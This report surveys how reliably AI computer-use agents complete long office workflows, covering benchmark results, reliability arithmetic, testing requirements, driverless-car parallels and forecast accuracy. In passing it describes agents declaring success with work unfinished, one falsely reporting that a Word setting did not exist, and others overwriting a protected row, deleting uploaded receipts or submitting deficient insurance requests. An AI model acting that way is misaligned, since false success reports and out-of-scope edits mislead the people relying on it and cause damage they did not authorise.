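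### What goes wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough, and that their failures more often came from losing track of what the task required. In one workflow, an agent fills in a purchase order while a manager posts messages that add an exception, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

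In another workflow, a moving advertisement covers a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot and clicks on it, but by then the advertisement has moved. A person would close it without thinking. This failure has little to do with the task's length, since one such advertisement could ruin even a two-minute booking.

According to the labels, GPT-5.5 also stopped or declared success with important work unfinished or unchecked in 83% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. A lack of steps seriously constrained one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 26 of Opus 4.7's.

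The developers also divided the logs into five-step windows and recorded what the agent was doing in each. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of the activity for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% of its activity on recovery and about 3% on repair. These agents left mistakes in most of their finished work, so the small share doesn't mean they had little to repair. Checking results took up only another 10% or so. The developers conclude that better self-repair would bring large gains. That is plausible, but the logs can't show how many more workflows an agent would complete if it spent more time on repairs.

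### Later scores

Newer models from Alibaba reached about the same level as Opus 4.8 by August 2026. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a completion rate of 18.5% and a partial score of 48.4% for Qwen-CUA. Qwen-CUA-Max, a larger version with more than a trillion parameters, scored 21.2% and 53.3%. Qwen-CUA-Max had a slightly higher completion rate than Opus 4.8 and a slightly lower partial score, but both differences are too small to mean much.

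Later results should be compared only on the same measure, because partial scores and completion rates rank models differently. In batched mode, GPT-5.5's partial score was slightly higher than Opus 4.7's, but it completed five percentage points fewer workflows. Claims of about 73% from August and September 2026 could be either measure, and only the developer's own account of the test can show which. A partial score of 73% would be 18 points above Opus 4.8's, while a completion rate of 73% would be three and a half times Opus 4.8's.

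Changes to the test setup can matter as much as the choice of measure. Most official entries rely on the mouse and keyboard, but the system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also run commands directly. The paper also replaces the official judge and simulated user with Qwen 3.7-Plus, the same model that runs the agent, so the model grades its own work for part of the score. By contrast, *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) reports its own runs alongside official results and states which models sent commands in batches.

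Newer models do considerably better on long command-line tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42.9% of 77 tasks. Counting a score of 0.95 as success adds four nearly correct tasks and raises the rate to 48.1%.

Astra's success depended heavily on the kind of work. By the looser standard, it succeeded on 28% of tasks drawn from existing workflows (13 of 47) and 80% of the others (24 of 30). Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from tasks that involve rebuilding software. Astra solved those in a median of 37 steps and 26 minutes, while Sol took 67 steps and 36 minutes and spent more of its early steps repeating commands.

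### The multiplication rule against the data

OSWorld tasks take leading agents about 30 steps on average. If Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of them and the risk is the same at every step, its chance of a fatal error is 0.6% per step. Extending this calculation to *OSWorld 2.0* gives four different forecasts for the same model on the same workflows.

| Unit of length | How much longer the new work is | Forecast | Observed |
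|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, batched mode | 3.4 times (103 steps) | 54% | 20.6% |
| Tool calls, single mode | 6.3 times (190 calls) | 32% | 18.5% |
| Tool calls, batched mode | 16 times (482 calls) | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| Human time | 48 times | 0.02% | 18.5–20.6% |

The forecast depends on the unit of length because the rule applies the risk to each unit the forecaster counts. If agents fail mainly by misreading the screen, each new screenshot adds a risk, so steps are the right unit. If they fail mainly by misclicking, tool calls are the better unit. Human time might be best if the risk comes from the amount of information the work involves. Nobody knows beforehand how much each kind of failure will contribute, and the mix may differ from task to task.

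Another problem with counting an agent's own steps is that the count depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that gives up early has a short run. A forecaster also can't know how many steps a future agent will take. Measuring length by the time a human takes avoids both problems, but it gave by far the worst forecast.

The same calculation for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 uses their OSWorld scores of 82.8% and 78.7%, respectively, and again assumes 30 steps per OSWorld task.

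| Model | Tool calls | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, single mode | 318 | 13% | 13.9% |
| Opus 4.7, batched mode | 597 | 2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5, batched mode | 150 | 30% | 13.0% |

The first forecast is almost exactly right, but probably by luck, because the single-mode forecasts are very sensitive to the rough figure of 30 steps. If Opus 4.8 had needed 20 steps per OSWorld task, its single-mode forecast would have fallen from 32% to 18%, which would also have almost exactly matched its result. Across the five combinations of model and mode, the forecasts based on tool calls range from 2% to 32%, while the results range from 13% to 21%. Both Opus models made far more calls in batched mode and completed slightly more workflows, although under the rule they should have completed far fewer.

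Another test shows that length can matter little when the work stays familiar. Tasks in Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* have about nine subgoals each, whereas most OSWorld tasks have only one. Claude Opus 5 completed 83.4% of OSWorld tasks. If each subgoal were as likely to fail as one of those tasks, it would complete about 19% of the longer tasks. It completed 75.7%, which requires a success rate of about 97% on each subgoal. Subgoals are often smaller than whole OSWorld tasks, so the 19% estimate is probably too low. Opus 5's completion rate was only about 8 points lower on *OSWorld-Pro* than on OSWorld. Opus 4.8, which had almost the same OSWorld score, dropped about 63 points on the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. Those workflows are longer than the tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*, but they also involve information hidden in old records, conflicting instructions and about 27 checkpoints that require exact results.

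### The same small job, many times

Repetitive work should be the best case for the multiplication rule, because each part is similar to the last. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 100 repetitive tasks, including entering a stack of receipts in an expense report, marking a class's exam papers and filling in an insurance claim from several documents. Each task takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps, and each receipt or paper is about as much work as a typical OSWorld task.

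| | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Single fields correct | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Subtasks correct, such as one receipt | 51.4% | 80.5% |
| Whole tasks completed | 11.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of eight agents, and none of the others completed more than 3% of tasks. If its subtasks succeeded or failed independently, a completion rate of 11.5% would correspond to only about three subtasks per task. With five subtasks per task, the expected completion rate would be 3.6%.

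The reported human completion rate is higher for whole tasks than for subtasks, which is inconsistent because completing a task requires getting every subtask right. Wu and colleagues must have used different standards or weights for the two rates, so the 71-point gap between people and GPT-5.4 on whole tasks may be somewhat exaggerated. The 29-point gap on subtasks is safer evidence that people are better at this work.

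The researchers also split the tasks by length. GPT-5.4 completed 16.2% of those that take a person up to 100 steps and 6.8% of those that take 100 to 200. If the second group is twice as long on average, the rule predicts 0.162², or 2.6%. This is again too low, but with about 50 tasks in each group, the difference is only two tasks. The share of correct subtasks fell much less proportionally, from 54.9% to 47.9%.

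Some failures involved the task as a whole rather than a single receipt or document. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five documents before moving on to the email that was supposed to accompany the finished form. It attached no files, typed the subject into the address field and never sent the message. Agents also tended to skip final steps that the instruction didn't mention, such as filling in an expense summary.

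Giving each receipt to a fresh agent with its own short instruction lowered the share of correct subtasks from 25% to 16% for Agent S2.5, a harness running GPT-5. In one run, the first four agents did their part correctly. The fifth wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were mistakes, deleted them, looked for the files in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found a form with all its numbers filled in, assumed that it only had to upload a receipt, and reported success. Dividing the work doesn't make errors independent if the subtasks share the same form.

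Showing the agent how to do the job worked better. A person demonstrated a few of the repeated subtasks once, and the software gave the agent the relevant part of the recording at each step. The share of correct subtasks rose from 25% to 41%. An employer with regular monthly claims could do the same, although more than half of the subtasks would still be wrong.

### Many steps in a few minutes

A task can have many steps without taking long. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones, Android phones and the web. People needed an average of 67.5 steps per task, four and a half times the 15 needed for OSWorld tasks, but took only 201 seconds, less than twice as long as for OSWorld. The researchers call these long workflows, which is fair by step count, but in human time they are much closer to OSWorld than to *OSWorld 2.0*.

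The success rates are also closer to OSWorld's. Claude Opus 5.5 completed an average of 68.5% of tasks across the platforms, compared with 77.3% for people who knew the basics of the software but hadn't seen the tasks.

| | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
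| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iPhone | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

The researchers adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each platform. Gemini completed 95.8% of the tasks on Linux and 18.8% on the iPhone. Since the tasks were similar in length, a difference that large must come mostly from the platform or the tools that connect the model to it. People's results varied by only about 11 points across platforms, and they did best on the 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. Opus 5.5 matched them there, although with so few workflows, each one changes the score by 8 points.

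A high OSWorld score didn't guarantee a good result even on Linux. Alibaba reported 86.1% on OSWorld for Qwen 3.8 Max, but the model completed only 6.3% of the Linux tasks in this test. Shen and colleagues showed the models only the current screenshot and the last three steps, so the model may have depended on a longer memory or a different harness. It may also have learned OSWorld's tasks too narrowly, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

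Agents also made errors that a quick look at the screen wouldn't reveal. In a simulated bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel service, a second agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

### METR's time horizons

METR's estimates are the best-known attempt to relate success to the length of work. For each model, METR fits an S-curve to the results on its mostly software tasks, with p as the success rate and t as the time a skilled person needs:

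ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × ln(t)

The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon equals 4^(−1/b). A small b means that an agent can do some very long tasks but is reliable only on very short ones.

If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for two leading models of 2025 show a much wider gap between the two horizons.

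| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

The 50% horizon roughly doubled between these models, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Wide variation in the difficulty of METR's tasks could explain the gap between the two horizons. Because of this gap, a forecaster who measures progress by the 50% horizon could badly overestimate the length of work an agent completes 80% of the time. All these estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

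Horizons for software don't carry over directly to office work. In 2025, METR compared domains and found that horizons for computer use, based on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, although they were growing at a similar pace. The gap was still large in 2026. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for software, while its successor, Opus 4.7, completed only 20% of the office workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* likewise concludes that trends in software horizons apply only partly to general computer use. It notes that agents need more steps on longer workflows, but that their success also depends on what they have to see and react to.

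METR can also no longer measure precisely how long a software task the best models can complete half the time. In May 2026, it estimated this length, called the 50% horizon, at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

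## How reliable must an agent be to work unattended, and how could that be shown?

Companies already use AI agents for real work, but most supervise them closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. The study covers agents of all kinds, including many that don't use a graphical interface. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. By comparison, the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* took 492 steps.

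The teams limited their agents in other ways too. Sixteen of the 20 set the sequence of work in advance and let the agent handle only the individual steps. Some agents could read company systems but not change them. One of these investigated technical faults and wrote a report for an engineer to act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, who can catch errors before customers see them.

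Few of the teams could have said how often their agents were wrong. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Only 31 survey respondents answered the question about evaluation, and 74% of them had people check the output. Checking can also take a long time. Teams whose agents handled insurance learned of some mistakes only when money was lost or a patient's approval was delayed.

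Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional networks and events, so their figures may not be typical. The figures also predate the models of 2026, and people have probably given agents more freedom since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer. This suggests that users trust the agent more, but trust can grow faster than reliability.

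A company may heavily restrict an agent even if it does well on benchmarks, as IBM did with CUGA. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, 2026) reports that CUGA led the published results on the web benchmark WebArena with 61.7%. IBM then piloted it with recruiters, who used it to answer questions such as which source of candidates to prioritise. For governance reasons, IBM switched off the agent's browser control and gave it 13 read-only data connections instead. CUGA scored 87% on 26 test tasks from this work, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 96%. The paper also reports that CUGA cut the time per question from 20 minutes to between two and five, but these figures come from simulated workflows and limited feedback. The agent had not yet reached full production.

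### Error rates from real use

The best public measurement of a computer-use agent in everyday use comes from a study of blind people. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight screen-reader users a GPT-5 agent for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, mostly Microsoft Office. Many commands were short, such as inserting a table or changing a font. The agent fully carried out 52.5% of the commands, made some progress on another 34% and failed outright on 13%.

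Even this figure is probably too high, because some participants stopped asking for the kinds of work the agent had failed at. Some also kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents. The published 95% interval of 49.8–55.3% treats every command as independent, but the commands came from only eight people, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so a current model would presumably do better.

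Some of the failures were hard to notice. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that it didn't exist. In an Excel task, the agent created the requested sheet but failed to detect that the task was complete and kept adding more.

Other field reports use easier measures than finished jobs. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a company pilot of an IT-support agent in which 95.3% of 1,586 tool calls succeeded. A call succeeds if the command runs, even if it was the wrong command or didn't fix the user's problem. The report bases its estimate that users could resolve 82% of cases themselves on an analysis of confidence rather than a count of solved problems.

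There are no public error rates for agents doing ordinary office jobs unattended. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that nobody maintains a public collection of field data that records both failures and how much work the agents did. Lists of incidents can't provide error rates without the number of jobs attempted, since ten deleted databases would be a high rate in a thousand jobs but a very low one in a billion.

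### The break-even success rate

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its failures cost. Suppose a company would otherwise pay someone $10 to do a job. A run of the agent costs $1, and a failure that nobody notices costs $200 to put right, on top of paying someone to do the job after all. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average saving per job is

10p − 1 − 200(1 − p) = 210p − 201

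Each success saves $9 and each failure loses $201, so one failure cancels the savings from about 22 successes. The agent saves money on average only if its success rate, p, is above 201/210, or about 95.7%.

In general, if V is what the job would otherwise cost, C the cost of a run and L the loss from an unnoticed failure, the highest failure rate at which the agent still pays is

(V − C) / (V + L)

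| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Break-even success rate | Failures allowed per thousand jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 70% | 300 |
| $200 | 95.7% | 43 |
| $2,000 | 99.6% | 4.5 |
| $20,000 | 99.96% | 0.45 |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would be profitable in the first row and ruinous in the others. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that programming assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

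The cost of a run can matter as much as the cost of a failure. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and succeeded 20.6% of the time. If a person would do the same work for $100, the agent would have to succeed more than 72% of the time to save money, even if its failures did no damage.

The calculation so far assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If people get 2% of these jobs wrong, with the same consequences, the agent's break-even success rate drops from 95.7% to 93.7%. Companies rarely know their own staff's error rate, so a trial should measure it alongside the agent's.

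An average loss can also be misleading. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures cost $101 each and the other costs $10,000. The average is still $200. A trial of 300 jobs at a 95.7% success rate would produce about 13 failures, and there is an 88% chance that none of them would be the expensive kind. In that case, the company would estimate the average loss at $101 and the break-even rate at 91.9%, and might approve an agent that loses money.

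### Checks that catch failures

A check lowers the success rate an agent needs to break even, because the company avoids most of the loss from any failure the check catches. Suppose a free automatic check catches 90% of failures and passes those jobs to a person. The average loss per failure falls from $200 to $20, and the break-even success rate falls from 95.7% to 70%. If the check catches only half of the failures, the break-even rate is 91.8%.

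Real checks add costs that raise the break-even rate. If this check also rejects a fifth of the correct jobs, and a person has to redo them, the rate rises from 70% to 75%. If the check is instead a person whose time costs $2 per job, the rate is 76.7%. At $9 per review, the agent can't save money even if it never fails.

A reviewer who reads only the final form can spot an empty field but not a plausible amount taken from the wrong receipt. The reviewer's 90% catch rate should therefore come from planting known errors in finished jobs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

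People can sometimes help with less effort by stepping in at known trouble spots. *AgentBay* (2025), a paper on a system that lets a person take over an agent's session, reports success rates above 95% in three scenarios, with 15 to 30 seconds of human work in each. In one of them, the agent had always failed alone because it needed a password that it wasn't allowed to have. Brief help can therefore remove a predictable obstacle, but the results are weaker evidence about errors that nobody sees coming. The figures also come from the system's own developers.

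The restrictions that Pan and colleagues found reduce L without making the agent more accurate. A read-only agent can't pay the wrong account, and an agent that drafts a message for someone else to send can do little damage before that person reads it. The restrictions also reduce what the agent saves, because someone still has to do the last step.

### Agents that know when to stop

An agent could also meet the bar if the company accepts only the results that are likely to be right. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of jobs. If it worked unattended on every job, the company would lose an average of $33 per job. Now suppose the agent reports high confidence on 70% of jobs and gets 98% of those right, but only 38% of the rest. If the company accepts the confident results and gives the other jobs to a person, it saves $4.80 on each accepted job, or about $3 per job overall after paying for the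 runs it discards.

Measured agents aren't yet that good at judging themselves. On *τ-bench*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs, and a successful run had a higher confidence score than a failed one 72% of the time. This could happen, for example, if the agent had high confidence in 72% of its successful runs and 28% of its failed ones. Its high-confidence runs would then succeed about 91% of the time, up from 79.5% overall but still below 95.7%. A stricter cut-off might reach 95.7%, but it would leave more of the work to people.

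Rabanser and colleagues collected confidence scores after each run. An agent that sends payments or submits claims has to be asked for its confidence before the final click, because a low score afterwards comes too late to stop the payment or claim.

An agent may also recognise a problem and carry on regardless. *Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on requests to insurers for permission to sequence a patient's genome, using a simulated insurer's website and 836 artificial patient records. Some records had deficiencies that should have stopped the agent from submitting the request. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95.45% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93.67%, but both almost never held back a deficient request. When Gemini 3 Pro only had to review the records, it identified 91% of the problems.

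The smaller Gemini 3 Flash held back most often, on 17.33% of the deficient records. It also completed only 56.05% of tasks, so it may have stopped more from incompetence than from caution. Similarly, in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several programs, an agent from UiPath did poorly in general but scored well on impossible tasks because it often judged tasks to be incomplete. Among the other agents, GPT-5.2 did best on impossible tasks, with 25%.

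These failures can make a high completion rate a misleading guide to unattended work. If one request in ten is deficient, an agent that handles 95% of the sound requests correctly and submits every deficient one gets at most 86% of its work right. A test containing only sound requests would not reveal this. Separating review from execution may help, since Gemini 3 Pro found most of the problems when reviewing was its only job. Nie and colleagues recommend splitting the work among several agents and keeping a person in charge.

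### How many test runs a claim needs

Once a company knows its bar, it has to show that the agent clears it. By the multiplication rule, an agent that fails on a share f of jobs has a chance of (1 − f)^n of getting through n independent jobs without a failure. If that chance is below 5% and the agent nevertheless makes no errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f. The number of jobs required is

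n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

or roughly 3/f. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Reliability to show | Jobs needed with no failures | Jobs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95.7% | 69 | 109 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testing for each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many jobs. A team that processes 20 expense claims a week could test for 99% reliability in 15 weeks, but testing for 99.9% would take almost three years. At the $72 per attempt in *OSWorld 2.0*, the runs would cost about $21,500 for 99% and $216,000 for 99.9%, excluding the cost of checking the results.

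An agent's true reliability must be well above the required level for it to have a good chance of passing. At 99.5%, it will get through 299 jobs without a failure only 22% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 74% of the time. The company should also fix the number of jobs in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the results look good.

The test jobs must be independent and resemble the real work. Running 30 different claims ten times each makes 300 runs, but if runs of the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 55 independent runs. Repeating jobs helps find the inconsistency that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues traced to chance, unclear instructions and changing plans, but it can't replace testing new ones.

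A record without failures is also evidence of reliability only if someone checked the work. If a reviewer notices only half of the failures, 299 jobs with no failures noticed support a claim of 98% reliability, not 99%.

Testing alone can't show that disasters are rare enough when the target is very low. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through test flights would take three billion hours without such an error. Aircraft makers therefore also have to argue from the design, for instance by analysing how each part can fail and adding a backup. An employer could similarly have a separate program block any payment above a set amount, whatever the agent decides.

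### Why old evidence expires

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a company should record every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow, and retest whatever the change affects. This rule is demanding because models change so fast. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 between November 2025 and June 2026. At that rate, several successors to a model would themselves be replaced before a three-year test of it ended.

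Upgrading to a better model can make a particular agent worse. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behavior, and a newer model broke their workflows. These teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. The need to repeat retraining after each upgrade also helps explain why most teams preferred written instructions to retraining a model.

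Evidence from before an update is still of some use if the new version gets the same results on several hundred past jobs and a reviewer finds no new kinds of error. But a short retest can miss a substantial decline. An agent whose reliability has fallen from 99% to 97% will still complete 50 jobs without a failure 22% of the time. The software that the agent operates also changes between updates to the agent, so the company needs to keep checking a random sample of finished jobs for as long as it uses the agent, including jobs for which the agent reported high confidence.

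### Counting failures in use

Continuous checking produces a record of failures, and engineers can fit a curve to it. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), General Electric engineer J. T. Duane took failure records for several kinds of machine, divided total failures by total hours of operation, and plotted the result against the hours. As engineers found and fixed faults, the points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. In the 1970s Larry Crow, working for the US Army, turned Duane's observation into a statistical model with confidence intervals. Engineers call such formulas reliability-growth models.

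In Crow's version, the expected number of failures after t jobs is

N(t) = a × t^b

Here a sets the scale and b shows whether the system is improving. Failures arrive at a constant rate if b is 1 and become rarer if b is below 1. The current failure rate is b × N(t) / t. When b is below 1, this is lower than the average so far, because the average includes the early period when failures were more frequent.

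Suppose an agent has 40 failures in its first 1,000 jobs and b is 0.6.

| Jobs so far | Total failures | Average per thousand | Current rate per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 159 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 634 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,524 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The failure rate falls by 60% when the number of jobs increases tenfold. This agent would need about 2.8 million jobs to reach one failure per thousand.

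A reliability-growth model tracks the failures of one deployed system as it does its own jobs, whereas a benchmark curve tracks the scores of the best new AI models on a fixed set of tasks. The system's failure rate falls because people log the failures and fix their causes, so there is no reason to expect it to fall if nobody does this. A company could buy a better AI model every few months and see rapid progress on OSWorld without learning anything about its own failure rate.

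For agents, Pan, Hong and Xie would count retraining, new instructions and tighter permissions as repairs, and measure exposure in hours of work or tool calls. A new model is also a repair, but it may fix dozens of old faults at once and add new ones, so the failure rate can jump in either direction, while the formula assumes a smooth decline. Starting a new curve for each major version would be safer.

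The model also assumes that the work stays the same. A company that gains confidence in an agent will probably give it harder jobs, so failures per job could rise even as the agent gets better at every kind of work it does. Like the power laws fitted to speech recognition, Duane's line includes no minimum failure rate, so extending it far beyond the data can be just as misleading.

### Driverless cars

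Driverless cars have the kind of record that agents lack, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement. A disengagement is when the car leaves self-driving mode, often because the safety driver takes over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2021) fitted several software reliability-growth models to these reports, adjusting for mileage, and found improvement at some of the four companies studied.

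Pan, Hong and Xie fitted a simpler model to the same companies' data from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate seems to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if failures were independent. When the researchers widened the margin of error to account for this, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from zero. Agent failures could also cluster, for example when a website changes its layout and every job that week fails.

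Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, less than a year after these data end. The two years of disengagement reports showed no clear trend, so they would have been a poor basis for predicting when that would happen. Disengagements are also a loose measure of danger, because a cautious driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a car can do something hazardous without the driver reacting. Companies also drive on different roads, so their disengagement rates aren't a fair way to compare them.

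Crashes are a better measure but are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as for the expense claims, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that they are 20% safer than people would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

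Self-driving car companies started in limited areas before they had that proof, kept safety drivers for years, and collected evidence as they expanded. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That is about a fifth of the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed for deaths, but it was enough for injuries because they are far more common.

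Self-driving cars took a long time to get from demonstration to public service. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, with researchers working the pedals. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Its public service in Phoenix began in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip. Even then, remote staff could advise the cars in ambiguous situations.

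Forecasters disagree about whether agents will take as long. Office agents have some advantages: a company can run thousands of them at once on copies of past jobs, and most of their mistakes won't injure anyone. But the same arithmetic applies to rare failures. To show by testing that its agent pays the wrong account less than once in 100,000 jobs, a company would have to check about 300,000 jobs and find no wrong payments. It would do better to require a person's approval before the agent pays any new account.

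## What have forecasters predicted, and how have their predictions done?

Most dated forecasts about agents predict test scores, which anyone can check once the date has passed. Survey respondents expected less progress on OSWorld than agents made. Forecasts for a well-known programming benchmark were too high, whether they came from people or formulas. Most forecasts of unattended work lack a date or a measure of success, so nobody can check them yet.

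### Forecasts of OSWorld scores

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own AI research by 2027. In the footnotes, the project forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and 80% in early 2026.

| Forecast | Best score at the time | First single model to reach it | First multi-part system to reach it |
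|---|---|---|---|
| 65% by mid-2025 | 60.8% (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Agent S3, October 2025 |
| 80% in early 2026 | 75.0% (March 2026) | Holo3, April 2026 | Pointer Agent, May 2026 |

The 60.8% came from CoACT-1, a system of several parts. The best officially tested single model scored about 44% at the time, so the first forecast was slightly too high if such systems count and far too high if they don't. The second forecast was late by a few weeks at most.

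The forecast referred to the original OSWorld, while these results come from the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Readers argued about this under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that judged the scenario to be running weeks late. One commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the old version and 35.8% on the new one, and estimated that the record on the old version was only about 55.6%. The author replied that Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%. But those two scores used different step limits. With 50 steps on both versions, Operator's score fell by only about a point. Results from two models aren't enough to say how the forecast would have done on the original test.

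Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the scenario, graded it in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

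Progress on OSWorld matched their overall figure at first and then exceeded it. *AI 2027* allowed about five months for agents to reach 65%. A single model took between seven and eight months, roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace, but the 80% score arrived almost on schedule. The scenario's authors have said it was faster than their median forecast, so progress slower than the scenario isn't necessarily slower than they expected.

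### A survey of 421 people

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to predict the top scores on several benchmarks at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the results. The benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real programming problems; Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which has seven machine learning problems where a human expert scores 1.

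| Benchmark | Record when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The OSWorld result of 72.6% is Agent S3's score with ten attempts per task. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by itself. The median respondent's forecast was therefore 13 points too low for the best system and 6 points too low for the best single model.

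Respondents who gave high forecasts tended to think OSWorld posed engineering problems that time and effort would solve. Those who gave low forecasts thought it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers this second argument overstated, since agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The respondents who gave low forecasts may therefore have been partly right about visual skills but wrong about the score.

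Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On OSWorld, 85.8% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration, though Epoch AI may have calculated that percentage before it raised the result to 72.6%.

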